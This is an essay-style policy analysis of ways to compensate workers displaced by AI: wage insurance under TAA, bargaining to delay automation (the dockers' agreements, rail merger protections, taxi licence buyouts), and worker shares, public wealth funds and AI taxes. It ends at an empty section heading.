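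In general, if R is the lowest income a worker would accept, the lowest wage she would accept is

(R − φw₀)/(1 − φ)

This wage falls quickly as φ rises. If an uncapped scheme covered three-quarters of the gap, the claims processor would receive $45,000 even in an unpaid job, and only the minimum wage would stop employers from offering her next to nothing.

An employer can capture the subsidy only if it knows who is insured and no rival will pay more. If another company still offers $44,000, she can take that job and receive $52,000 including the subsidy. Under TAA, employers generally did not know which workers received payments, because the state paid the workers directly. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had little reason to set wages with them in mind.

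### What happened at age 50

Hyman and colleagues linked Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions to payroll records for 76,500 workers who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. They compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those just under 50. If officials had certified the layoff, both groups could get retraining and longer unemployment benefits, but only the older group could get wage insurance immediately.

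Disability rules also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, the study made the same comparison among 48,500 workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so any sudden change in their employment at 50 probably came from the disability rules.

Two years after losing their jobs, denied workers just over 50 were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be employed than those just under 50. Among the 28,000 certified workers, those just over 50 were 8.8 points more likely to be employed. Together, these differences give an estimated effect of about 16 points. The effect ranged from 8 to 17 points over the first two years and faded to zero after four.

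Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned $18,260 (27%) more over four years than certified workers just under 50, who earned $68,630.

Much of this $18,260 gain comes from the comparison with denied workers. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* shows that denied workers just over 50 earned about $14,000 less over the four years than those just under 50. The gain among certified workers alone was therefore only about $4,000. If something other than the disability rules lowered the older denied workers' earnings, the $18,260 estimate is too high.

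A check at age 55 supports the larger figure. Disability rules loosen again at 55, while eligibility for wage insurance stays the same. Employment among certified workers fell at 55 by about as much as it fell among denied workers at 50, which suggests that the disability rules have an effect of this size.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an exploratory study, had found only small effects. It compared people aged 50 to 54 with people aged 45 to 49. Older workers are less likely to find new jobs anyway, which hid the jump at 50.

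### Why new wages did not fall

The 2024 study found no sign that eligible workers accepted lower pay. In their first full quarter back at work, they earned $338 more than ineligible workers, who earned about $7,900, but the difference could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that eligibility lowered pay by up to 11%.

The study also estimated what each new employer typically paid, based on its industry, age and size. By this estimate, eligible workers' new employers paid as well as other workers' employers, and the results rule out a shortfall of more than about 3%. But this is little evidence for or against employer capture, since a company that normally pays well could still have offered an insured worker less.

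Hyman and colleagues explain the result with a model of job search. In each period, an unemployed worker chooses how hard to search and the lowest wage she will accept. Wage insurance makes any offer below her old wage more valuable, so she searches harder. It also makes her willing to accept a lower wage, which gets her back to work sooner but should reduce her pay.

However, wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. The model assumes they fall by about 2.4% a quarter, a figure from earlier research. A worker who returns sooner therefore chooses from better offers, which almost makes up for her being less selective. In the simulations, wage insurance lowers quarterly pay in the new job by only $31 to $61.

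The model fits the pay figures better than the time out of work. Eligible workers' first spell without a job was one quarter shorter than other workers', which averaged about six quarters. The model predicts a reduction of only about half a quarter. This prediction is within the study's margin of error, but it suggests the true effect could be smaller than the main estimate.

About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from more time in work. Wage insurance did not noticeably change the share of people who found a job at some point in the four years, which was about 80% in both groups. It also did not lead more people to change industries, which its early supporters had hoped it would do. If AI is replacing office staff across the insurance industry, the claims processor could take a lower-paid job at another insurer and soon lose that one too.

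### Did it pay for itself?

The study estimates that the government saved $10,818 per eligible worker. Slightly more than half came from lower unemployment benefits, and the rest from tax on higher earnings.

Hyman and colleagues estimated the cost from the average recipient's payments, about $5,600, and a survey in which 53% of eligible workers knew about the programme. If everyone who knew about it had claimed the average amount, payments would have been about $2,970 per eligible worker, and administration added about $149. The savings were more than three times the total cost. The programme still saved money when the calculation used only the certified workers.

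Part of those savings might not carry over to a scheme outside TAA. Under TAA, certified workers in training could draw unemployment benefits for two years or more, so getting someone back to work three months sooner usually saved the government three months of benefits. Ordinary benefits commonly stop after 26 weeks, so if wage insurance shortened someone's time out of work from 18 months to 15, the government would collect more tax but save nothing on benefits.

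The extra tax came to about $5,000 per worker, more than the cost of about $3,100. But if the true effect on earnings were half as large, the extra tax would be about $2,500, and the scheme would no longer pay for itself. It could still be worth having, since most programmes that help the unemployed cost the government something.

TAA's more generous unemployment benefits probably do not explain why its wage insurance got people back to work. When Hyman and colleagues cut unemployment benefits in their model from ten quarters to two, the effect of wage insurance on time out of work shrank by at most 7%.

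### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two foreign programmes give less reason for optimism. Hyman and colleagues attribute their weak results partly to the entry rules.

| | Canada's Earnings Supplement Project | Germany's Entgeltsicherung | TAA from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap covered | 75% for two years | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second | 50% for up to two years |
| Who could take part | A random sample of displaced workers in five cities | Displaced workers aged 50 or over | Trade-displaced workers aged 50 or over |
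| Main entry rule | Find full-time work within 26 weeks | Apply before starting the new job | No 26-week deadline or prior application |
| Take-up | Low | Low | Over 30,000 recipients by 2021 |
| Effect on employment | Modest | Too uncertain to tell, or minimal | Up 8 to 17 points over two years |

The 26-week deadline probably explains part of the Canadian result. In a follow-up survey, the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work in time. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the same deadline would have excluded them.

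TAA's wage insurance pilot also had a 26-week deadline, and few workers received payments. Take-up rose markedly after the rules changed in 2009. But the pilot had other problems, including low awareness and a requirement to choose between wage insurance and retraining, so the deadline may not fully explain the low take-up.

A deadline should also encourage people to look harder for work at first. Canadians who could find work in time had more to gain than Americans, because the Canadian scheme covered 75% of their loss. If wage insurance strongly affects job search, the effect should have shown up among them, but the sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

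In a German experiment, researchers told some eligible workers about a wage insurance scheme. Awareness rose but take-up increased only slightly, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Workers who asked about the subsidy two days after starting a job were already too late. Other German studies found that job agencies did little to promote programmes for older workers, and that workers struggled to get approval for jobs outside collective bargaining agreements.

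The entry rules explain the low take-up of the Canadian and German schemes fairly well. But those schemes might not have matched TAA even without the rules, so the strong evidence for wage insurance still comes from one American programme.

A related Canadian programme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, worked despite having a deadline. It paid people leaving welfare half the difference between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. Employment and earnings rose by about as much as under TAA, and the programme paid for itself. Because a fixed benchmark doesn't depend on a previous wage, a government could also use one to subsidise a 23-year-old's first job, though it would then be compensating low earnings in general rather than displacement.

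### If millions of workers were insured

The American study measured a programme too small to affect what employers offered. Its results rest on the assumption that workers with and without wage insurance face the same job offers. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn in *Wage Insurance* (2024), on the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, that a larger scheme might lead employers to offer lower wages.

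Suppose AI displaces 20,000 claims processors in one state, and most of them apply for office jobs that pay $44,000. Employers know that nearly every applicant is insured. If they cut the salary to $40,000, an applicant who used to earn $60,000 loses only $2,000 a year, because the state pays the other $2,000. Employers can therefore cut pay further before applicants turn them down.

A 23-year-old applying for the same job has no old wage to insure and loses the full $4,000. A 45-year-old also loses the full amount if the scheme only covers workers aged 50 and over. A large wage insurance scheme could therefore lower the pay of people it doesn't cover.

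One remedy is to base the payment on typical pay for the new occupation in that region. If office clerks typically earn $44,000, the claims processor would receive $8,000 a year whatever her new job paid. If an employer cut her pay to $40,000, she would lose the full $4,000, so she would have more reason to refuse. Neither she nor the employer would gain by hiding part of her salary. But if she could only find a job at $36,000, she would still get just $8,000, so the payment would match her actual loss less closely, a weakness Parsons also found in severance schedules.

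The savings also depend on the number of vacancies. If those offices have only 5,000 jobs to fill, insured workers can get them sooner, but somebody else then has to wait longer. The state pays wage insurance to the person who gets the job and unemployment benefits to the person who would otherwise have got it, so the savings in the American study would largely disappear.

Hyman and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between counties with high and low unemployment. This is somewhat reassuring about weak job markets, but a few insured workers can get hired ahead of other applicants in a way that thousands can't.

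### If AI lowers pay or leaves few jobs

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job, but AI could also reduce the pay of people who keep theirs. Suppose AI makes claims work so much easier to learn that every insurer now pays $44,000 for it. The claims processor gets nothing from the scheme if her employer keeps her at that salary, but she gets $8,000 a year if it dismisses her and a rival hires her for the same pay.

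Two insurers could therefore each dismiss 100 claims processors and hire the other's at lower pay, and the state would make up part of the difference for all 200. TAA did not pay people who returned to their old employer, but that rule would not stop two separate companies from exchanging staff. Officials could look for large groups moving between the same two firms, but some of those moves would be genuine.

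A permanent fall in pay would also outlast the insurance. If the claims processor earns $16,000 a year less until she turns 65, she loses $144,000 over nine years. Under TAA's later cap, wage insurance would replace $10,000 of that, or about 7%, and would help her only through the first year or two.

In the search model's simulations, wage insurance shortened time out of work most when wage offers fell quickly, and its effect was about 40% smaller when offers did not fall. If AI steadily reduces pay in an occupation, workers could face falling offers even if employers did not mind how long they had been unemployed. Encouraging them to take a job early could then be useful, provided the job lasts.

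Wage insurance does little when there are few jobs to take. If only ten of 100 displaced claims processors find work, the scheme tops up the wages of those ten and pays nothing to the other 90, who have lost the most. In that case Marinescu would rely more on her dividend for everyone. Anthropic warns that some early measures could worsen a lasting fall in demand for labour by tying income more closely to employment.

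### What current proposals leave open

Hyman and colleagues trace the idea of wage insurance in American policy back to a 1984 proposal. In *Wage insurance* (2016), Litan presented it as a potentially bipartisan way to help the middle class. Litan has since proposed a related plan, with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

The proposals from Anthropic and Third Way do not settle most of the terms that shape incentives. Anthropic proposes a cap and a time limit without giving figures for either, and it sets no minimum age. It acknowledges that the evidence from Canada and Germany is "less encouraging" than the evidence from the United States. In Third Way's plan, Horwitz and Moller leave the age limit and the length of the payments open, and do not mention a cap.

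A cap matters most for well-paid workers. If a lawyer's salary falls from $200,000 to $100,000, an uncapped scheme that covers half the gap pays $50,000 a year, more than many taxpayers earn. A cap of $10,000 over two years limits that cost and leaves the lawyer with a strong reason to look for better pay, but it covers only 5% of the $200,000 lost in that time.

The length of the payments involves a similar trade-off. A longer scheme would replace more of a lasting loss, but workers would also spend longer losing part of any raise to lower payments. Extending payments to four years without raising a cap of $10,000 would not help the claims processor earning $44,000, who would still reach the cap after 15 months.

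The best American evidence applies to people who lost their jobs at about 50. A scheme for younger workers could have different effects, since they have more years to benefit from learning a new trade. There is no strong reason to exclude a 45-year-old with the same loss, but the estimated savings may not apply to her.

A minimum age can also reward workers for delaying a new job. TAA counted a worker's age on the day she started her new job. Suppose she is three months short of the minimum age of 50 and has an offer at $44,000 that the employer will hold open. Waiting costs her $11,000 in wages, but she receives about $5,000 in unemployment benefits and can then collect $10,000 in wage insurance, so she comes out $4,000 ahead. Counting her age at dismissal would remove her reason to wait, but her old employer could then help her qualify by dismissing her a few months later.

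## Payments to workers who can block automation

Workers who can delay a new machine receive payments based on how much the delay would cost their employer, whereas wage insurance payments depend on how much a worker loses.

Suppose a port operator has automated cranes ready to start. The cranes are worth $50 million to the operator, and each month of delay costs it $2 million. They would displace 200 dockers, who would lose $30,000 each, or $6 million in total. If the dockers could delay the cranes for ten months, the operator would pay up to $20 million to start now, but it could offer them nothing if they had no way to cause a delay.

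The two sides would probably settle below the maximum. The table assumes that they split the savings from avoiding the delay evenly and that delaying costs the dockers nothing.

| How long the dockers can delay | Most the operator would pay | Payment if they split it | Dockers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $0 | $0 | $6 million |
| 2 months | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| 6 months | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
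| 10 months | $20 million | $10 million | $6 million |

The payment matches the loss at six months only by coincidence.

Delay often costs workers money too. If each docker earns $5,000 a month, a ten-month strike would cost them $10 million in wages, more than the $6 million they are trying to protect, so the operator may not believe the threat. Dockers who can refuse to work with the cranes and still be paid are in a much stronger bargaining position.

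Hold-up can also stop worthwhile investment. Suppose the cranes cost $35 million to install. After that cost, the operator would gain $15 million, or $9 million if it also compensated the dockers for their losses, so the investment is worthwhile. But once the operator has spent the $35 million, the dockers can demand up to $20 million. An operator that expects to pay them more than $15 million won't order the cranes. The problem gets worse if the crane mechanics and the clerks can each cause a delay too, because the operator might be able to afford each group's demand but not all of them together. A large settlement for one group also gives the next group a reason to resist.

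### The case for letting workers bargain

Workers with no power to delay automation have often received compensation late or not at all. Trade adjustment money, for example, often arrived only after people were back at work. Dockers who accepted the cranes and trusted the government to compensate them afterwards would be taking a large risk, because they would have nothing left to bargain with if the money never came.

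Bargaining can also prevent automation that does more harm than good. An operator that owed the dockers nothing would install the cranes even if they were worth only $4 million to it and the dockers would lose $6 million. If the dockers could block the cranes, they would refuse any offer below $6 million, and the operator would drop the plan.

Finally, a payment can speed up adoption, because experienced workers know how to make a new system work and how to make it fail without openly disobeying anyone.

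According to an opinion piece in Capital & Main, only workers with powerful unions, such as longshoremen and steelworkers, have seen their pay rise with their productivity. If so, workers who can bargain have reason to do so, but bargaining offers little to everyone else.

### The West Coast agreement of 1960

In the 1950s, longshoremen in US West Coast ports worked under rules that required more labour than the job needed. They could limit a sling load to 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to come off it and touch the dock before it went aboard. Eight men usually worked in each hold.

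According to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, the longshore workers' union, the ILWU, decided informally in 1957 to let employers buy out these rules. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo, and the union thought new methods were coming anyway.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) required employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The annual payment was about 5% of what they spent on longshore labour. In return, the union gave up the double handling of cargo, accepted a minimum of four men in the hold, and let employers set heavier loads, within safe limits, wherever the work had changed.

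The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement, and it guaranteed the men a minimum weekly income if the changes reduced their hours. It did not cover hours lost in a recession. Only fully registered men qualified, so casual and less senior workers got nothing from it.

The agreement also gave the union a reason to comply. If the union ignored an arbitrator's ruling or stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their annual contribution.

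By 1965 the ports handled 31% more cargo per hour of labour than in 1960, according to figures in Keesling's study. They handled 2.4 times as much by 1970 and 5.6 times as much by 1977. Hartman, in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity*, attributed the gain in the first five years mainly to the end of inefficient practices, not to new machines. The agreement therefore probably caused much of the early improvement. Containers explain more of the later gains, and the ports would probably have adopted them under any contract.

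Employers kept only part of the early gain. Labour costs per hour rose by 29% between 1960 and 1965, so the labour cost of moving a ton fell by only 2%. By 1970, that cost was 30% below its 1960 level.

Growing trade helped the deal last. Longshoremen worked about as many hours in 1969 as in 1960, so the income guarantee faced little strain. By 1977 their hours had halved.

A new contract in 1966 dropped the guarantee and put more of the money into retirement. A man of 62 with 25 years' service could collect $13,000 when he retired. If he kept working after qualifying, he lost $83.33 of it a month, up to $3,000. The negotiators wanted to deter men from postponing retirement in the hope of a better offer in the next contract.

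In 1971 the longshoremen went on strike for a total of 134 days, largely over containers and guaranteed work. According to *Wage Chronology* (1974), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and some others 18 hours' pay. Employers would contribute up to $5.2 million a year, partly from a $1-a-ton charge on certain containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports. A federal judge ruled the charge illegal within three months of the settlement.

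The strike supports both views of bargaining. Employers had paid for flexibility twice and still faced the longest longshore strike in American history. But the longshoremen had given up their work rules and then lost their income guarantee just before containers began to cut their hours. Without the power to strike, they might not have regained the guarantee.

### Containers and cranes on the East Coast

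Ports on the East and Gulf coasts have a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In New York, it negotiated a Guaranteed Annual Income to relieve the unemployment that came with containers. Appeals court judge Mahoney explained in 1986 that the plan topped up wages and government benefits to a guaranteed minimum. For a longshoreman below that minimum, an extra day's wages reduced the top-up, much as under the Redwood programme. The NYSA-ILA contract for 2004 to 2010 still included a fund for the guarantee, decades after containers arrived.

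The container royalty gives workers a better reason to accept the technology. Employers pay a charge on containerised cargo, so workers as a group gain when the ports handle more containers. But workers must log a set number of hours to qualify (SAGCD-ILA, *WGMA Locals Only*, 2021), so someone who loses her job to a container crane soon loses the royalty too, while those still working keep receiving it.

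Air Freight News reports that West Coast ports gained more from containers in the 1960s than East Coast ports, and attributes the difference to union resistance to automation in the east. The comparison is weak evidence about the 1960 agreement, because growth in trade with Asia favoured the West Coast anyway.

The ILA's leader, Harold Daggett, has since pointed to the West Coast as a warning. The Journal of Commerce reported that he showed members a video blaming automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach for the loss of some 600 jobs. Maersk, whose sister company runs one of the terminals, disputed the video's claim.

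In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed the East and Gulf Coast ports for three days. John Drake of the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that more than $2.1 billion in trade passes through them each day. Most delayed cargo arrives eventually, so a short strike causes losses far smaller than the value of the trade it delays. But much of the loss falls on importers, exporters and their customers, who press both the employers and the government to settle.

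The strike ended with a tentative deal to raise wages by about 62% over six years, provided the two sides could agree on automation and other matters by January 15. The Journal of Commerce (2024) estimated that the raise would cost $4.95 billion through 2030. The union's members earned $2.9 billion in 2023.

The final contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and runs until September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. It includes the full raise and job protections linked to automation. It also returns all container royalty money to the union, according to SAGCD-ILA's *ILA Ratifies Six-Year Master Contract with Nearly 99% Approval*.

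In 1960 the West Coast employers paid the union to give up restrictions on new methods, whereas in 2025 the East Coast employers granted a large raise and accepted restrictions as well. Hold-up accounts for only part of the $4.95 billion, since shipping companies were making large profits and workers wanted a share. But employers that want more automation after 2030 will have to negotiate again with a union that has just seen how much a three-day strike can achieve.

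The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) told the Port of Los Angeles that West Coast contracts allow automation. Longshoremen have done fairly well under these contracts. Fully registered longshoremen who were paid for at least 2,000 hours averaged $225,848 a year, according to the association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). This average comes from employers and excludes workers who were paid for fewer hours or were not fully registered.

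### Did protecting rail workers prevent mergers?

American rail unions can influence the regulators and politicians who decide on mergers, though they can't veto one themselves. In 1933 Congress barred railways from cutting their workforce below that May's level when they combined operations under an emergency law. This removed much of the reason to combine, since most of the savings would have come from cutting duplicate jobs.

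Three years later, most railways and unions agreed to replace the freeze with payments. Someone who lost her job in a merger could draw 60% of her pay for up to five years, or take a lump sum of up to a year's pay. In *New York Dock Railway v. United States*, the appeals court judge Waterman (1979) called this agreement the blueprint for all later protection. The court upheld new terms, the New York Dock conditions, which raised the payment to full pay for up to six years. They also made the cause of a worker's loss easier to prove. She has to identify the merger that harmed her and the relevant facts, and the railway must then prove that something else was responsible.

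Such a payment is less likely to deter a merger if the savings are large and lasting. Suppose a merger permanently eliminates a $60,000 job. At 5% interest, the saving is worth $1.2 million today, and six years of full pay costs about $305,000, a quarter as much. But if the railway would have closed the line after six years anyway, the payment equals the entire saving.

In one early case, the railways stood to save more than they would pay to protect workers. In the late 1930s two related companies, part of the Rock Island railway, wanted to combine their offices, which would displace 49 people and move 20 more. The regulator expected the protection to cost $290,000 over five years and the savings to be at least $500,000, according to *The Small Book of Railroad Employee Protections* (Griffin, 2017), a history by a lawyer for rail unions.

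Payments could also turn opponents into supporters. When the Pennsylvania and New York Central railways announced their merger in the 1960s, the unions called it "the most catastrophic proposal" ever put before the public, Time's *Railroads* reported. The unions supported it after the companies offered $78 million in severance and relocation pay and agreed to spread 8,000 job cuts over eight years, according to a later Time article. The merged company went bankrupt in 1970 for many other reasons. Conrail, which had its own costly income guarantee, later took over its lines.

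Large railways merged despite protection, and only seven major ones were left by 1996. Berndt, Friedlaender and colleagues (1991) found in *Mergers, Deregulation and Cost Savings in the U.S. Rail Industry* that mergers between 1974 and 1986 still reduced the need for labour, although deregulation probably reduced it more. Protection may have deterred other mergers, but nobody can count those that railways considered and never proposed.

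The regulator treated small, unprofitable lines differently. In 1985 it decided not to require protection when a new company bought a line, because requiring it "would discourage acquisitions". Many small railways started up after 1980, which fits the regulator's view. But Congress had also made it easier to sell lines and set freight rates, so the growth can't show how much protection had mattered.

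The exemption also gave companies a way to avoid paying. In 2014 a newly formed company with no railway bought more than 600 miles of track, and a large railway group then took control of the company. Unions argued that the new company was not truly independent, but the regulator rejected the challenge. By then Congress had taken away the regulator's power to require protection for workers in such sales, so they could not rely on a promise of protection that earlier regulators had often kept.

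To win support for its takeover of Norfolk Southern, Union Pacific is offering more than the law requires. According to Union Pacific (2026), everyone with a union job when the merger is approved will have one for life, and most unions at the two railways now support the deal. The track workers' union, BMWED, thinks the promise is weaker than the New York Dock conditions (*Teamsters Rail Conference Rejects Union Pacific’s Weak Protection Plan*, 2026). Its president refused to accept the same terms "in return for our unions' support", Common Dreams reported. The regulator has not yet decided on the merger.

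A lifetime job guarantee can also be bad for the workers who have it. A consultant quoted in FreightWaves' *Rail merger* said that after an earlier merger, some protected workers had to report to a room with nothing to do, and others stayed in jobs they disliked because they would have lost the guarantee by leaving.

### Buying out taxi licences

Licences can block a new technology as effectively as a strike, at least while the government enforces them. In the Australian state of Victoria, taxi operators needed one of a limited number of licences, which sold for around A$500,000 in Melbourne at their peak, before Uber entered the market without them.

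In 2017 the state abolished the old licences. It paid owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. To help fund this, it introduced a levy of A$1 on every trip, by taxi or ride-hailing car, from July 2018. Both Uber's customers and people who still took taxis therefore paid part of the cost of opening the market.

The payment went to whoever owned the licence. An investor who had never driven a taxi could collect A$100,000, while a driver who had rented a licensed car for 20 years got nothing for the licence. Owners who had bought near the peak recovered only a fraction of what they had paid. But the state took away the owners' power to exclude competitors when it paid them, so they could not sell that power again.

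### One payment or many

A single payment works well when workers can permanently give up whatever lets them block a change, as the taxi owners did. A union can't easily do this, because its members will still be able to strike when the contract ends. If the port operator pays the dockers $10 million today, they may ask for more next year.

Paying in instalments gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement. The operator can stop paying if the dockers block the cranes, and the dockers can resist again if the operator stops paying. At 5% interest, $1.3 million a year for ten years is worth about the same as $10 million now. As with severance, the operator should pay the whole sum in advance into a trust that releases it year by year.

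If only dockers who stay at the port share the $1.3 million, a docker who finds work elsewhere gives up $6,500 a year. The union also has a reason to keep old work rules in place, because its members' income depends on their ability to block automation. Paying the same 200 people wherever they work removes both problems.

In July 2025, after a strike of almost 11 months, video-game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract that preserves their power to refuse the use of digital replicas of their voices or movements. Companies need a performer's informed consent to create a replica, and must pay her for using it. During a strike, she can suspend her consent to the use of her replica in new material. Without that clause, a company could use replicas to replace striking performers. The contract requires companies to pay for using replicas but not for eliminating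 jobs, so a performer who loses work to a wholly synthetic voice may get nothing from her replica rights.

Claims processors have no such rights, but they may have some power while their employer still needs them. Suppose an insurer needs 100 of them to check its AI system's decisions for six months, and each month of delay would cost $500,000. If they refuse together and can't be replaced quickly, the insurer would pay up to $3 million, or $30,000 each, for their help. They would need to agree on the payment before the six months begin, because the insurer has no reason to offer it once the system works without them.

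## Shares in AI profits

The claims processors can bargain only until the AI system works without them, but a share in the profits would keep paying them after that. They could own part of the company that dismissed them, own part of a fund that belongs to everyone, or receive money from a tax on AI companies. Each arrangement gives them different reasons to want more or less AI.

### Shares in the company that dismissed her

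Kaminska (2026) argued in *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes* that companies should have to give shares to workers they replace with AI. The size of the stake would depend on the worker's old salary and the productivity gained by replacing her. She could live on the dividends or sell the shares. The company would issue new shares, so it would need no cash and taxpayers would pay nothing.

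Suppose the insurance company replaces 500 claims processors and owes each of them shares worth a year's pay, $60,000, or $30 million in total. If the AI system adds $50 million to the company's value, the existing shareholders still gain $20 million. If it adds only $20 million, they lose $10 million and will not want to go ahead. Kaminska wants the scheme to deter such replacements, but thinks the cost would not hurt a viable company. Its shareholders would still bear that cost, as they would any other charge for dismissing people, so the company would have the same reason to deny that AI had replaced anyone.

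The proposal covers cases where AI replaces labour inside a firm, whether or not the worker is formally an employee. The insurer could therefore avoid it by outsourcing the work, just as it could avoid a charge on its own use of AI.

The claims processor would own about 0.006% of the insurer. If the insurer were private, she would have no market for her shares, and the controlling owners could pay themselves high salaries instead of paying dividends to everyone. A weak company might be unable to pay in shares at all. If the insurer were worth $20 million, no number of new shares could give 500 people a total of $30 million.

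Once a displaced worker owns shares in the company, she gains when it profitably replaces her former colleagues. If replacing one of them adds $100,000 to the company's value and costs $60,000 in new shares, the existing shareholders together gain $40,000. If she owns 0.006% of the company, her part is $2.40, which is unlikely to make her campaign for dismissals.

The larger problem is that shares in one company protect her against only one kind of job loss.

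| Why she loses her job | Shares in her employer | Shares in a broad fund |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer's AI system cuts its costs | Probably rise | Little change |
| A rival's AI system ruins her employer | Become worthless | May rise |
| AI investments fail and cause a recession | Fall | Fall |

Kaminska accepts that displaced workers would benefit only while their old employer stayed solvent. Selling the shares immediately would avoid the risk that the employer fails later, but the scheme would then be severance that the shareholders pay for. If a rival has already ruined the employer, the workers would have nothing of value to sell.

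### A fund or account that everyone owns

OpenAI has suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold shares in AI companies and the wider economy. Every citizen would receive part of the returns, regardless of their starting wealth, according to The Decoder. AI companies would provide some of the initial money, The Next Web (2026) reported, but OpenAI did not settle how much. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

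Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a more definite plan from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a one-time tax that would transfer half the stock of leading AI companies to a public fund. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year for dividends and other purposes, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, The Center Square reported. Dividends would reach that level if they received the whole payout, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. That would replace less than 2% of the claims processor's old salary.

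Anthropic's proposed investment accounts would go to children first, then to young adults entering work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Holders could spend the money on retraining, moving or new qualifications. An account that starts with $5,000 and grows by 5% a year holds about $5,500 after two years and $13,300 after 20. It would help a 23-year-old who loses her job 20 years later much more than a 56-year-old who loses hers after two.

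Lobbying to get an occupation onto the list would only get its members their accounts sooner, since every working-age adult eventually gets one. Restricting what people can buy with the account could lead someone who needs rent money to enrol in a cheap course that comes with an expensive laptop, then sell the laptop.

In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Navin Girishankar proposes an "AI Homestead" policy, named after the law that gave American settlers public land. Federally supported ventures that use enough AI would have to give their workers equity, without a universal fund or account. This would help people who work at those ventures, but not a claims processor who has just left an insurer. A venture near the threshold could also avoid the requirement by describing less of its work as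 AI. The plan also includes training vouchers, rights over personal data, cheap computing power for communities that host data centres, and insurance for job losses directly related to automation, which would require a test of whether automation caused the loss.

### When the fund and wages fall together

There is a good argument for giving workers capital. If AI takes over more of the work, less of the economy's income goes to wages and more to owners, so a worker who holds shares gets back some of what she loses in pay. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can eventually do every essential task. Once it can, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing hardware and robots, which remain scarce while software becomes abundant. The paper concludes that widely spreading the income from this capital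 is the most promising way to reduce inequality permanently.

Their result also suggests that a fund should not hold only the companies that develop AI models, because the profits may end up with whoever owns the chips and machines. However, the result applies to the long run, in an economy where AI succeeds. In the recession in the table's last row, employers dismiss people while share prices fall. If the Sanders fund lost 40% of its value, its payout would fall from about $1,030 a person to $620 when more people needed it.

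The fund could smooth its payments by basing them on its average value over several years. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* raises the possibility of dividend formulas that adapt to conditions. But a fund that keeps payments up while its assets lose value has to sell shares at low prices, which leaves less for later years.

### Taxes earmarked for workers

Kelly's bill would finance a trust fund with taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits", according to Roll Call. The government would lend the fund an initial $30 billion. Part of the money would raise unemployment benefits, so each person's payment would depend on their old wage, not on the year's AI profits. If the claims processor would otherwise get half her old pay, raising that to 75% for 26 weeks would cost $7,500. The $30 billion would therefore cover four million people like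 her if the fund spent nothing on its other programmes.

After that, the fund would depend on the taxes. Companies cut their advertising in a recession, which is also when more people claim benefits, so the fund would need either a large reserve or the right to borrow again.

Leahey (2026) pointed out that the bill's tax on AI use defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. A letter rejecting an insurance claim might take up three kilobytes, whereas a five-megabyte picture takes up 500 units. If the bill taxes each unit of output equally, the tax on a system that replaces a claims processor could be almost nothing, while the tax on making birthday cards with AI would be hundreds of times as high per item. Companies would also have a reason to compress their files, even though doing so wouldn't save jobs.

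Casar's bill would tax large AI companies based partly on the value of their tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, until unemployment passes 5%. If the insurer spends $2 million a year on AI services, the 3% tax on that amount would be $60,000, which is unlikely to stop the insurer from replacing a whole department.

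Some developers publish their models for anyone to run, so no AI company sells the tokens. According to Rep. Greg Casar, the company running the model would pay the tax instead, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The insurer could avoid the tax by switching to such a model and saying it wanted faster decisions, not fewer staff.

Casar's bill funds jobs rather than benefits, so the money would go to states, cities, unions and other organisations, which would then depend on the tax. A city that used the tax to pay its nursery staff would have a reason to oppose a safety rule that reduced AI use, even if the staff had no opinion on it.

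According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a tax specifically on AI to achieve far less than its supporters hope. They would instead tax capital income more heavily in general, which would raise money from AI without anyone having to define AI. Congress would still have to decide whether displaced workers got any of the money.

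### Profit thresholds and profits that move

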